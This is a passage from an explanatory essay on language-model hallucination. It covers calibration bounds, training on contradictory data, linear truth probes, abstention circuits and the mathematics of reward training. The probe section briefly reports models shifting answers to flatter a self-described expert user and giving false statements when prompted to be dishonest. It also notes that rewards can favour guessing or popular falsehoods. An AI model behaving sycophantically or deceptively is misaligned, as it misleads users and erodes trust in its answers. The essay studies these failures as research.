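
A model that always abstains is a counterexample to any stronger claim. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a more useful counterexample, a system that combines a question-and-answer database with a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never makes a false statement as long as the database is correct. This is consistent with the theorem because the system abstains far more often than people do in writing, so its δ is large. It also predicts text very poorly.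 Theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas describes a similar trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data either produces some invalid output or fails to cover the full range of valid text.

The theorem also applies much less directly to deployed assistants than to base models. Post-training with rewards usually makes calibration worse, and once δ exceeds the singleton rate, the bound is no longer above zero. The chatbot that gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday had been through post-training, so the theorem can't fully explain its answers. The researchers explain such cases with a separate argument, that tests reward guessing. Even for base models, the paper's evidence that δ is small is indirect. It reprints OpenAI's calibration chart for GPT-4, but that chart covers multiple-choice questions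 with four possible answers, and Kalai and Vempala had already noted that their theory needs a different kind of calibration. Measurements of base models on short factual answers are closer to what the theory requires, but they don't measure δ either.

Another objection is that few facts are completely arbitrary. People called Noel are more likely than most to have been born in December, and it is easy to predict where someone will eat if they go to the same restaurant every day. If such clues narrowed each missing birthday down to two equally likely dates, a calibrated model would be wrong about half of them. With a missing mass of 20%, its rate of false output would be about 10% instead of nearly 20%. Kalai and Vempala allow for some predictability. If the most likely unseen claim is r times as likely as the average one, the term for the ratio of facts to falsehoods becomes r times as large.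 The bound therefore remains useful when facts are slightly predictable, and correctly falls to zero when they are very predictable.

The assumption that errors are uniform applies only to the classification test, which draws falsehoods with equal probability. The theorem holds however unevenly a model distributes its false output. It matters more which strings count as plausible. If someone added a billion absurd strings to the list of errors, the classifier would correctly reject nearly all of them, the misclassification rate would fall towards zero, and the bound would be useless. The theorem is informative only when the list consists of mistakes that a model might actually make. The proof also assumes that each fact has a single wording and that users ask about the same subjects as the training text. The researchers expect more errors where these assumptions fail.

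In its summary of the paper, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, OpenAI says that no model will ever be 100% accurate, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find out, but that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. To do this, the model needs some sign of its own uncertainty. A calibrated base model has one in the birthday example, because it gives a high probability to Einstein's birthday but not to any date for a person who isn't mentioned in its training text. A program could replace every answer whose probability is below 50% with "I don't know", which would remove the false birthdays and keep the true ones. The resulting system would say "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in the training text, so it would no longer be calibrated in the theorem's sense, and the theorem would not rule out its being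 right every time it answered.

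## When predicting text makes a model favour or represent the truth

A model that declines to answer when its confidence is low will stop inventing birthdays, but it will still repeat any error that most of its training text repeats. Declining also doesn't help where right and wrong answers are equally common. However, real models don't match their training text exactly, and the differences might make them favour answers that follow from a few reusable rules over scattered mistakes.

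### Equal numbers of right and wrong solutions

To test this idea, Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on contradictory mathematics. The main corpora contain 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Every problem appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors are random in one corpus, while in another each type of problem has a single false rule that generates all its wrong solutions.

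Researchers usually test which solution a model favours by comparing the probability it gives the correct solution with the probability it gives a single wrong one. This comparison misleads when there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose a problem has ten wrong answers, and a model has learned that half of all solutions in its corpus are right but not which error goes with which problem. It gives the right answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The right answer is ten times as probable as any wrong one, even though the model has only matched the frequencies in its corpus.

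Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error generator could have produced, which is 12 per problem on average:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ))

A model that matches the corpus has a share of 50%, however many forms the errors can take. The table gives this share for four model sizes, next to two measures that use only the one wrong solution in the corpus. Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems on which the correct solution has a lower average loss per token than that wrong one.

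| Parameters | Random errors: share against all possible errors | Random errors: share against the one in the corpus | Random errors: pair accuracy | Consistent false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

At 86 million parameters, the correct solution has an advantage of 9 points over random errors, while pair accuracy suggests an advantage of 37 points. Smaller models spread probability over strings that never occurred, so their low shares don't mean that they favour errors. On a similar corpus with no errors, the smallest model gave the correct answer a share of only 64%, compared with 99.7% for the largest. On a second corpus with a different generator, the advantage appeared from 12 million parameters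 and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

Predicting a share of 59% fits this corpus slightly worse than predicting 50%. Splitting the probability 59 to 41 between two equally frequent sides gives an average loss of 0.710 nats per solution, compared with 0.693 for an even split. A model at the minimum of the loss would not have the advantage, so it must come from how these models learn.

Against the consistent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size. Its shares are a little below 50% because the false solutions are slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among problems with solutions of equal length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%. Models favoured the false solution more often as the false rule became more common, in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed it and in 90% when 80% did. Making random errors more common had a much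 weaker effect. With four randomly wrong solutions for every correct one, a model that matched the corpus would give the correct solution a share of 20%, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%.

The result was similar for consistent errors in real text. Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and made false copies by making the same substitutions throughout, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on both versions favoured the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

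Random errors split their probability among different wrong answers. This makes pair accuracy a poor measure of preference, but it helps anyone who asks for the most probable answer. If the wrong answers share 50% of the probability, the right answer can still be the most probable one, even though it is no more probable than all the wrong answers combined. When the 86-million-parameter models took the most probable token at every step, they solved 53% of problems after training with random errors and 36% after training with the false rule. A popular misconception about Australia's capital is more like the false rule, because most people who get the capital wrong name the same city.

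### Errors that a model can predict

The first version of the preprint attributed the advantage to compression. A model with a lower loss could encode its training text in fewer bits, and a short rule takes fewer bits to store than thousands of unrelated mistakes. A false rule should therefore do worse the longer it is to describe. Krestnikov has withdrawn this explanation because two experiments designed to support it failed under the new measure.

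In one of them, each type of problem had several competing false rules. Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79% but left the share almost unchanged (47.9% to 47.8%). The other used a single false rule for multiplication, which added an offset from a table to the correct product. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the correct answer's share against the one error in the corpus rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, while its share against all possible errors fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. A model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over many wrong answers, so the one error in the corpus gets less of it and the correct answer scores higher on the narrower measure.

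The version with one entry is also an exception to the main result, because the correct answer has an advantage at every size even though the false rule is consistent. Krestnikov's only explanation for the difference is that the rule corrupts just the first multiplication and leaves the rest of the solution correct.

A further experiment kept the set of possible wrong answers fixed, at about 17 or 18 per problem, and varied the rule, here called a selector, for choosing which one appeared in the corpus. The simplest selector, which a model can easily learn, used the last digit of one number in the problem. Others combined two or three last digits, or all the numbers in the problem. The table gives the correct answer's share on new problems. This share is measured against all the possible errors, except in the second row, where the false rule allows only one.

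| How the corpus picks the wrong answer | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| One consistent false rule | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| By one digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| By two digits | 49.2% | not tested |
| By three digits | 48.8% | not tested |
| By all the numbers | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% | 99.0% |

No model learned the selector that uses all the numbers, and its effect was about the same as picking errors at random. The correct answer lost its advantage only when a model could at least partly predict which error would come next. Even so, the models trained with the one-digit selector did not switch to the false answers. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still had a 65% share against the wrong answer that the selector picked. Its total share is below 50% because the other wrong answers also received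 probability. This could mean that the models had merely become less certain of the arithmetic. Krestnikov deleted the trained models and kept only the ratios of their probabilities, so this can't be checked.

One author did all of this work, and most conditions have only two to four training runs. The strongest results concern formal mathematics, and a 413-million-parameter model with an older design showed hardly any preference for correct answers (51.2%). Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial systems, which are far larger. The preprint is more convincing because Krestnikov withdraws its main explanation, and it gives a good reason to distrust earlier results that compared a right answer with a single wrong one. It supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that next-token training can favour correct answers over unpredictable errors but usually doesn't favour them over consistent ones.

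### Reading truth from a model's vectors

A model that gives the true and false answers equal probability might still distinguish them internally. A transformer computes a vector for each token in a series of steps called layers, and researchers can record these vectors and look for a pattern that separates true statements from false ones. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, define it as

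P(statement is true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here h is the vector at the last token of a statement, μ is the average of such vectors, and w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The function σ turns the score w · (h − μ) into a probability. Researchers train w on statements they have labelled true or false and leave the language model unchanged. They call w a truth direction because it is a direction in the space of vectors.

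Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one.

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network to separate true from false statements about subjects such as cities and animals. Collin Burns and colleagues found a similar pattern without labels, using the constraint that a statement and its negation must have opposite truth values. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that a linear probe was enough. They also found that one direction worked across different topics and sentence structures, and that altering the vectors along it changed the model's output.

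A probe always depends on its labels or on some other assumption about truth. It can show that a vector contains information correlated with those labels, but its success alone doesn't show that the model uses this information, let alone has beliefs. It also doesn't explain why training to predict the next token should produce a truth direction.

### Why recognising unreliable text lowers the loss

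A model can lower its loss by distinguishing reliable sources from unreliable ones, and vocabulary and layout often identify the source. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, consider a text without such clues. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that recognises the first statement in a document as false can then give more probability to false continuations later in the document.

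The evidence comes from 71,274 mentions of events in 2,913 news articles. Annotators had labelled each mention as certainly true or certainly false, and 2.09% were certainly false. If the false mentions were scattered independently, two mentions from the same article would both be false in 0.044% of cases. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high. The proportion of false mentions also varied 23% more between articles than chance would predict.

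However, these figures may not measure false claims. The labels follow a scheme for the factuality of events, in which "certainly false" normally means that the text says an event did not happen. In "The company did not close the factory", the closure would count as certainly false even though the sentence may be true. The figures could therefore show that denials, rather than falsehoods, cluster in articles. It is plausible that falsehoods cluster too, since some authors are less reliable than others, but this corpus is weak evidence for it.

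The main experiment uses an artificial language in which every text has four tokens, x y x′ y′. x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital of France" and "Churchill's nationality", and y and y′ are attributes, such as "Paris" and "British". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a text are correct; otherwise, both are random. A model that has memorised the correct attributes can check whether the first attribute is correct and use the result to predict the second.

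The saving is easy to calculate if there are very many attributes, A in number. A model that ignores the first attribute gives the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and each other attribute about (1 − ρ)/A. Its average loss on y′ is

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/A)

A model that uses the first attribute can be certain after a correct one, for a loss of zero, and divides its probability evenly after a random one, for a loss of log A. Its average loss is (1 − ρ) log A. Subtracting this leaves

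H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty about whether a text is of the correct or the random kind. The saving is greatest when half of the texts are correct, at 0.693 nats (one bit). It falls to 0.500 nats when 80% are correct and 0.056 nats when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how a transformer with a single layer can use this. After training, the subject token adds to the vector the attribute that the model has memorised for it, and the attribute token subtracts itself. They do the same for the subject with the signs reversed. These contributions cancel when the text agrees with the memorised fact, and otherwise remain and make the vector longer. If every contribution has length one, the squared length of this part is 0 after a correct attribute and 4 after a wrong one.

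The network then rescales all vectors to the same length. After a correct attribute, the vector contains little besides the prediction for the second attribute, so rescaling enlarges that prediction and makes the model more confident in it. After a wrong attribute, the leftover contributions take up much of the fixed length, so the model spreads probability more evenly across the possible second attributes. The paper proves that in this model a linear probe can separate correct from incorrect texts at the first attribute only if the network includes the rescaling step.

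Training had two phases. In a version with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% correct texts, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, and by then it gave the correct second attribute a probability close to 1 in every text, including the random ones. A linear separation appeared only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. It appeared quite abruptly, and the probability of the memorised attribute in random texts fell at about the same time. The separation took longer to appear when a higher proportion of texts were correct, and in this version it did not appear when all of them were.

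The same sequence occurred when the researchers trained small transformers of up to nine layers on pairs of ordinary English sentences. But they chose the pairs so that both sentences were true or both were false, which builds the hypothesis into the data. For a more realistic test, they asked Llama-3-8B, a pretrained model, to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. Its average loss on the correct language was 1.52 nats higher after two false sentences than after two true ones, which makes the correct language about 4.6 times less probable.

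The hypothesis predicts this drop, but the drop would also occur if the model simply continued the pattern of its context. In a more specific test, the researchers subtracted the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones, and added three times the difference to the model's vectors in one layer. The probability of the correct language tended to rise, even after false sentences. The information that a probe finds in that layer can therefore affect the output, although Ravfogel and colleagues don't expect a full-size model to use exactly the same mechanism as their one-layer model.

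In this work, the "true" attribute is the one that follows a subject most often in training. If a corpus mostly named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a text that named Canberra would look unreliable. The mechanism detects disagreement with what the model has memorised, even when that memorised information is false.

### Negated sentences, typos and flattery

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggested that this failure depended more on the language model than on the probes. It trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones about the same facts, in models of up to 70 billion parameters. However, it counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a weak standard for a truth detector.

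Poulis and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the choice of layer. They trained probes on the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of this form. But on sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both types of sentence.

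A probe that only registered whether the city and the country belong together would behave just like the early ones. It would give "Paris is in France" a high score and "Paris is not in Australia" a low one, although both are true, because Paris goes with France and not with Australia. The one-layer model in the experiments on co-occurrence detects the same kind of match between a subject and its usual attribute. To separate true negated sentences from false ones, a network also has to take the "not" into account, and it seems to do so several layers later.

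Other failures remained in the later layers. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." On these lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of only 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. But a probe trained on single sums like "37 + 15 = 52" separated true from false statements about cities with an AUROC of 0.96, which suggests that the vectors contain something more general than facts about each topic. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models, which had at most nine billion parameters, could solve the harder tasks.

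A probe can fail because it learned the wrong direction or because the model's vectors don't contain the information. To separate these explanations, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on altered statements instead of applying old ones. Negation did not harm their non-linear probe's performance, so the vectors evidently do distinguish true from false negated statements. But typos, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish all made true and false statements harder to separate. The decline was about as steep for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form. With the non-linear probe, separation declined fastest in the largest Llama model.

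Some of these alterations are artificial, and a machine translation or a badly garbled sentence may have lost part of its meaning. Even so, the decline suggests that a truth direction depends partly on how closely a statement resembles ordinary training text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found a more limited problem in medical questions, where negation and a change of corpus caused probes to fail but a change of register, such as from technical to everyday language, made little difference.

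How well a probe detects falsehood also depends on the kind of falsehood. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested Llama-3.3-70B on statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics. Probes trained on one of these types worked well on the others. But they scored close to chance (AUROC about 0.55) on answers that the model had changed to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that the user expected a false statement. A probe trained on all the data did well everywhere, which shows that a shared direction exists even though training on a single type doesn't find it.

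The true statements from fiction include "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", which fits the novel but describes something that never happened. A direction that marks this statement as true can't represent only facts about the world. It may represent something closer to what a knowledgeable reader would accept in context. Steering the model toward more accurate answers along the direction shared by all types of truth slightly reduced performance, whereas steering along a direction specific to one type helped.

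### Signals of not knowing

When the training text doesn't contain someone's birthday, it would be useful for a model to represent that the answer is missing. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025) reports directions inside models that separate people and films a model can recall facts about from those it can't. Changing a model's internal vectors along these directions affected its behaviour.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how such a signal can fail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller assistants. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns inside the network that they can link to a concept, and for circuits, which are sets of features that affect one another. One circuit is on by default and makes the model reply that it doesn't have enough information to answer. When a question is about someone well known, such as the basketball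 player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppresses this circuit and the model answers. The circuit stays on for the unknown name Michael Batkin, so the model declines to answer.

When the researchers artificially switched on the features for a known answer, the model quite consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same failure can happen without interference if the model recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. An example would be a scientist whose name is on many papers but whose birthday appears nowhere on the web. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

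Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining in ten post-trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of their method is a simple measurement, which they make just before the model's first output token:

margin = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins an abstention

A positive margin means that answering is more probable than abstaining. For one unanswerable question, a small Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, so the most probable opening of an answer was about 26 times as probable as the most probable opening of an abstention. The sign of the margin matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

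The questions came from three collections. Some have no definite answer, some come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and some need several documents, one of which is missing. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with a mean AUROC of 0.811. But it was at or above zero for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

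The other half of the method is to find the parts of the network that produce the margin. Each part adds something to the final vector, so the margin is approximately the sum of the parts' contributions. Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to every part and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. In one run they also pushed all the gates to open, and in another they pushed them all to close. The parts whose gates resisted this pressure form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of all parts.

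The parts of a model that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining in later ones. Even when a model eventually abstained, the contributions towards answering built up through about 80% of its layers before the balance shifted towards abstaining. This is almost the opposite of the default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The models, questions and methods all differ, so both accounts may be right about the cases they cover, but neither should be taken as a general description of how language models abstain.

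Making the parts that favour abstaining up to three times as strong reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%. It also raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%, so much of the effect was a general shift towards "I don't know". A small classifier that used the circuit's individual contributions chose correctly between answering and abstaining in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the margin, and reduced unnecessary abstentions to 12.7%. A similar classifier that used randomly chosen parts was hardly better than the margin, at 69.4%.

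Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these mistakes are a failure of control rather than of knowledge. The classifier's gain supports this for some questions, because it used information that was already inside the model and had not determined the output. But an average AUROC of 0.811 doesn't show that this information was present every time a model answered wrongly. The classifier still chose wrongly in nearly one case in five, and for those questions the model may have had no usable sign that the answer was missing.

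## How a numerical reward changes what a model says

If a model answers even though its own vectors show that the answer is missing, penalising such answers might stop it. Pretraining can't penalise them because it only scores text that already exists. In reward training, the model writes an answer to a prompt, and a separate procedure gives that answer a numerical score, called the reward. The training program then makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less probable. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and researchers call the model in training the policy.

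### The policy gradient

The program tries to raise the average reward J. For a prompt x with possible answers y,

J = Σ P(y | x) × r(y)

Nobody can compute this sum because there are far too many possible answers, but a program can estimate its gradient from a few samples. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇J = Σ P(y | x) × r(y) × ∇ log P(y | x)

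The factor P(y | x) weights each answer by how often the model gives it. Averaging the rest of the expression over answers that the model actually samples therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the sum. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, derives this result and the usual form of the update:

change in parameters = α × average over sampled answers of (r(y) − b) × ∇ log P(y | x)

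The last factor, ∇ log P(y | x), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make this answer more probable. By the chain rule of probability, it is the sum of the directions for the answer's tokens. The number in brackets is the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline b. The baseline is usually an estimate of the average reward for this prompt. The update makes the answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The factor α is the learning rate.

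The baseline reduces noise in the updates. If every answer scores either 10 or 11, an update without a baseline makes every sampled answer more probable, and the better answers gain probability relative to the others only after many samples. With a baseline of 10.5, the advantages are −0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities must add up to one and the effects of shifting every score equally therefore cancel out.

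The formula contains the gradient of the model's log probability but not the gradient of the reward, so the reward can come from anything that returns a number, including a person, a program or a random number generator.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second scores 1. If each answer has its own logit, the average gradient is

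∂J/∂zⱼ = pⱼ × (rⱼ − J)

J is 0.3 here, so the gradients are −0.15, 0.21 and −0.06. One step with a learning rate of 1 changes the probabilities to 0.435, 0.374 and 0.190. The corresponding expression for next-token training was pⱼ − fⱼ, which is zero when the model matches the corpus. The reward gradient is zero only when every answer the model still gives has the same reward, so further steps push the probability of the second answer towards 100%.

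### Eight answers to one question

An older method called proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the reward, and uses its predictions as the baseline. This network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of answer i is

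Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers score 1 and the other six score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The two high-scoring answers each have an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and the other six each have −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero. These figures follow *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of the squared deviations by the size of the group. Statistical software often divides by one less than the group size, in this case seven, which gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

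A high-scoring answer counts for more when it is rare. If only one of the eight answers scores 1, its advantage is +2.65, but if seven score 1, each gets only +0.38. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, whether the answers were all right or all wrong. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right, and that a variant of GRPO omits the division for this reason.

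In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer has the same advantage. Suppose an answer to a mathematics problem reaches the right result but also mentions that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the procedure checks only the result, the update raises the probability of "Sydney" along with the rest. Such a false remark becomes more common if it happens to accompany a successful method. If it appears equally often in high-scoring and low-scoring answers, the updates roughly cancel out. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version that scores each reasoning step, which gives different tokens different advantages.

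Sampling answers takes a lot of computation, so training programs often update the model several times on the same group of answers. At each update, PPO and GRPO divide each token's new probability by its probability when it was sampled. Once this ratio leaves a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, they remove the incentive to push it further out. This clipping limits how far a single batch of answers can move the model.

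### A penalty for moving away from the starting model

If training continues until the average reward, J, is as high as possible, the model gives only top-scoring answers. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse and points out that even a perfect reward would cause it. If a single poem had the highest score, the model with the highest J would answer every request for a poem with that poem.

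The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If P₀ is the starting model's probability and P the new one, the objective becomes

Σ P(y) r(y) − β Σ P(y) log(P(y) / P₀(y))

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new model and the starting one, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best solution is

P*(y) = P₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

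β log Z − β Σ P(y) log(P(y) / P*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on P, and the sum in the second is again a divergence, which is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when P equals P*.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes the result as the starting model "exponentially tilted" by the reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to work on control theory from the 2000s, which language model researchers largely rediscovered.

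The table applies it to the three answers.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | below 0.001 |
| Second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.76 | above 0.999 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.07 | below 0.001 |

At β = 1, exp(1/1) is 2.718, so the second answer's weight becomes 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815, while the other two keep weights of 0.5 and 0.2. Dividing by the total of 1.515 gives the probabilities in the fourth column. At β = 0.5, the multiplier is 7.39. When two answers have the same reward, the model keeps the preference between them that it learned before reward training, so the first answer remains 2.5 times as probable as the third in every column.

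Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answers are, in order, "Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne". Reward training with β = 0.5 then raises the probability of the true answer from 30% to 76%. Now suppose the order is "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", and the reward comes from people who think Sydney is the capital. Every number in the table stays the same, but training now raises the probability of a false answer. The calculation uses the starting probabilities, the rewards and β, so truth can affect the result only by affecting one of these.

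Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. This helps explain why the penalty preserves variety, but the "evidence" is about which texts score well, not which claims are true. The result would give the probability that each answer is true only if the starting probabilities were sound estimates of that probability and exp(r/β) were proportional to how well each answer explains some real evidence. A reward of 1 for a preferred answer doesn't measure how well it explains evidence. The reward favours the answer by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, even though the evidence about Australia is the same in both cases.

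### A different target from next-token training

*DeepSeekMath* describes supervised training and reward training with the same gradient formula, in which a coefficient multiplies ∇ log P. In next-token training on example answers, the coefficient is always 1, so training makes every example more probable. In reward training, the coefficient depends on the score and can be negative.

| | Next-token training | Training with rewards |
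|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Mostly people | The model in training |
| Unit of scoring | Each token | Usually a whole answer |
| Effect on the text | Always more probable | More or less probable, depending on the advantage |
| Best result without a penalty | Probabilities that match the data | All probability on top-scoring answers |

A human-written answer of 500 tokens provides 500 training targets, one for each position. A sampled answer of the same length receives one numerical reward, which doesn't specify a better answer. But the reward gives the model information about its own mistakes, which may never appear in human text.

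The divergences also run in opposite directions. Next-token training minimises Σ f log(f / p), which weights each logarithm by the frequency in the data. Reward training with a penalty minimises Σ P log(P / P*), where the weights are the model's own probabilities. Suppose the ideal distribution gives two good answers 50% each, and a model gives them 99% and 1%. The first divergence is then 1.61 nats and the second is 0.64. If the model drops the second answer entirely, the first divergence becomes infinite, while the second rises only to 0.69. Because dropping an answer increases the second divergence by only a limited amount, reward training can remove a common misconception or a rare truth, depending on the scores.

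### Answers that the model never samples

The average gradient for an answer is pⱼ × (rⱼ − J), where pⱼ is the answer's probability, rⱼ is its reward and J is the model's average reward. If an answer is very improbable, its gradient is close to zero, even if it is the only answer that would score 1. In practice, training uses sampled answers, so an answer that is never sampled can't be rewarded. With 16 samples per question, an answer with a one-in-a-million chance appears in about one group of samples in 62,500.

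In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this with an artificial task that rewarded a model only for producing a particular film quotation. They used 10,000 samples to estimate each model's probability of producing the quotation before and after training.

| Model | Before reward training | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
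| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation. After the researchers used ordinary supervised training to raise the quotation's probability to 42.8%, reward training raised it to 100%. They also trained all four models to avoid the quotation until its probability was 0.00%, and none of them recovered.

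Partial credit can help a model learn to reach answers that it rarely gives. On one competition mathematics problem, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters started at 3.9% accuracy. Training that rewarded only the right final answer raised its accuracy to 10.2%, while training that also rewarded reaching any of five intermediate results raised it to 92.2%. Clay and colleagues conclude that reward training can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces, contrary to a common view that such training only selects among abilities the model already has.

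The evidence is weaker for answers with no measurable probability, though. After training with partial credit, the model that had been trained to avoid the right answer still had 0% accuracy, even though its partial score rose to about 0.6. Someone also has to know the solution to decide which intermediate results deserve credit. That was possible for a single old competition problem but would be much harder for an open research question.

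The same researchers gave models random rewards, which contain no information about the answers. With 10,000 prompts on many subjects, a version of the OLMo 3 model became much less certain of its output and lost ability on all three tests they used. With 100 mathematics prompts, its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge hardly changed. A Qwen model, however, became better at mathematics under random rewards on a narrow set of prompts, as an earlier study had also found. Clay and colleagues think this training reinforced reasoning that the model already used often. On average, a random reward makes no answer more or less likely, so accumulated chance or details such as clipping must account for the changes. A higher score after reward training therefore doesn't prove that the reward contained information about which answers were right.

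### From video clips to reasoning models

In 2017 this research mainly used games and simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to define with a formula, such as a backflip. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in about 3 to 5 seconds. A network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions supplied the reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach the backflip.

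Ouyang and colleagues (2022) applied this method to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Labelers compared the models' responses to prompts from OpenAI's customers, so the rewards measured human approval. The resulting InstructGPT models followed explicit instructions more reliably. ChatGPT, which came out later that year, was also trained with rewards that measured human approval, and Lambert writes that its developers were widely known to have used a version of PPO.

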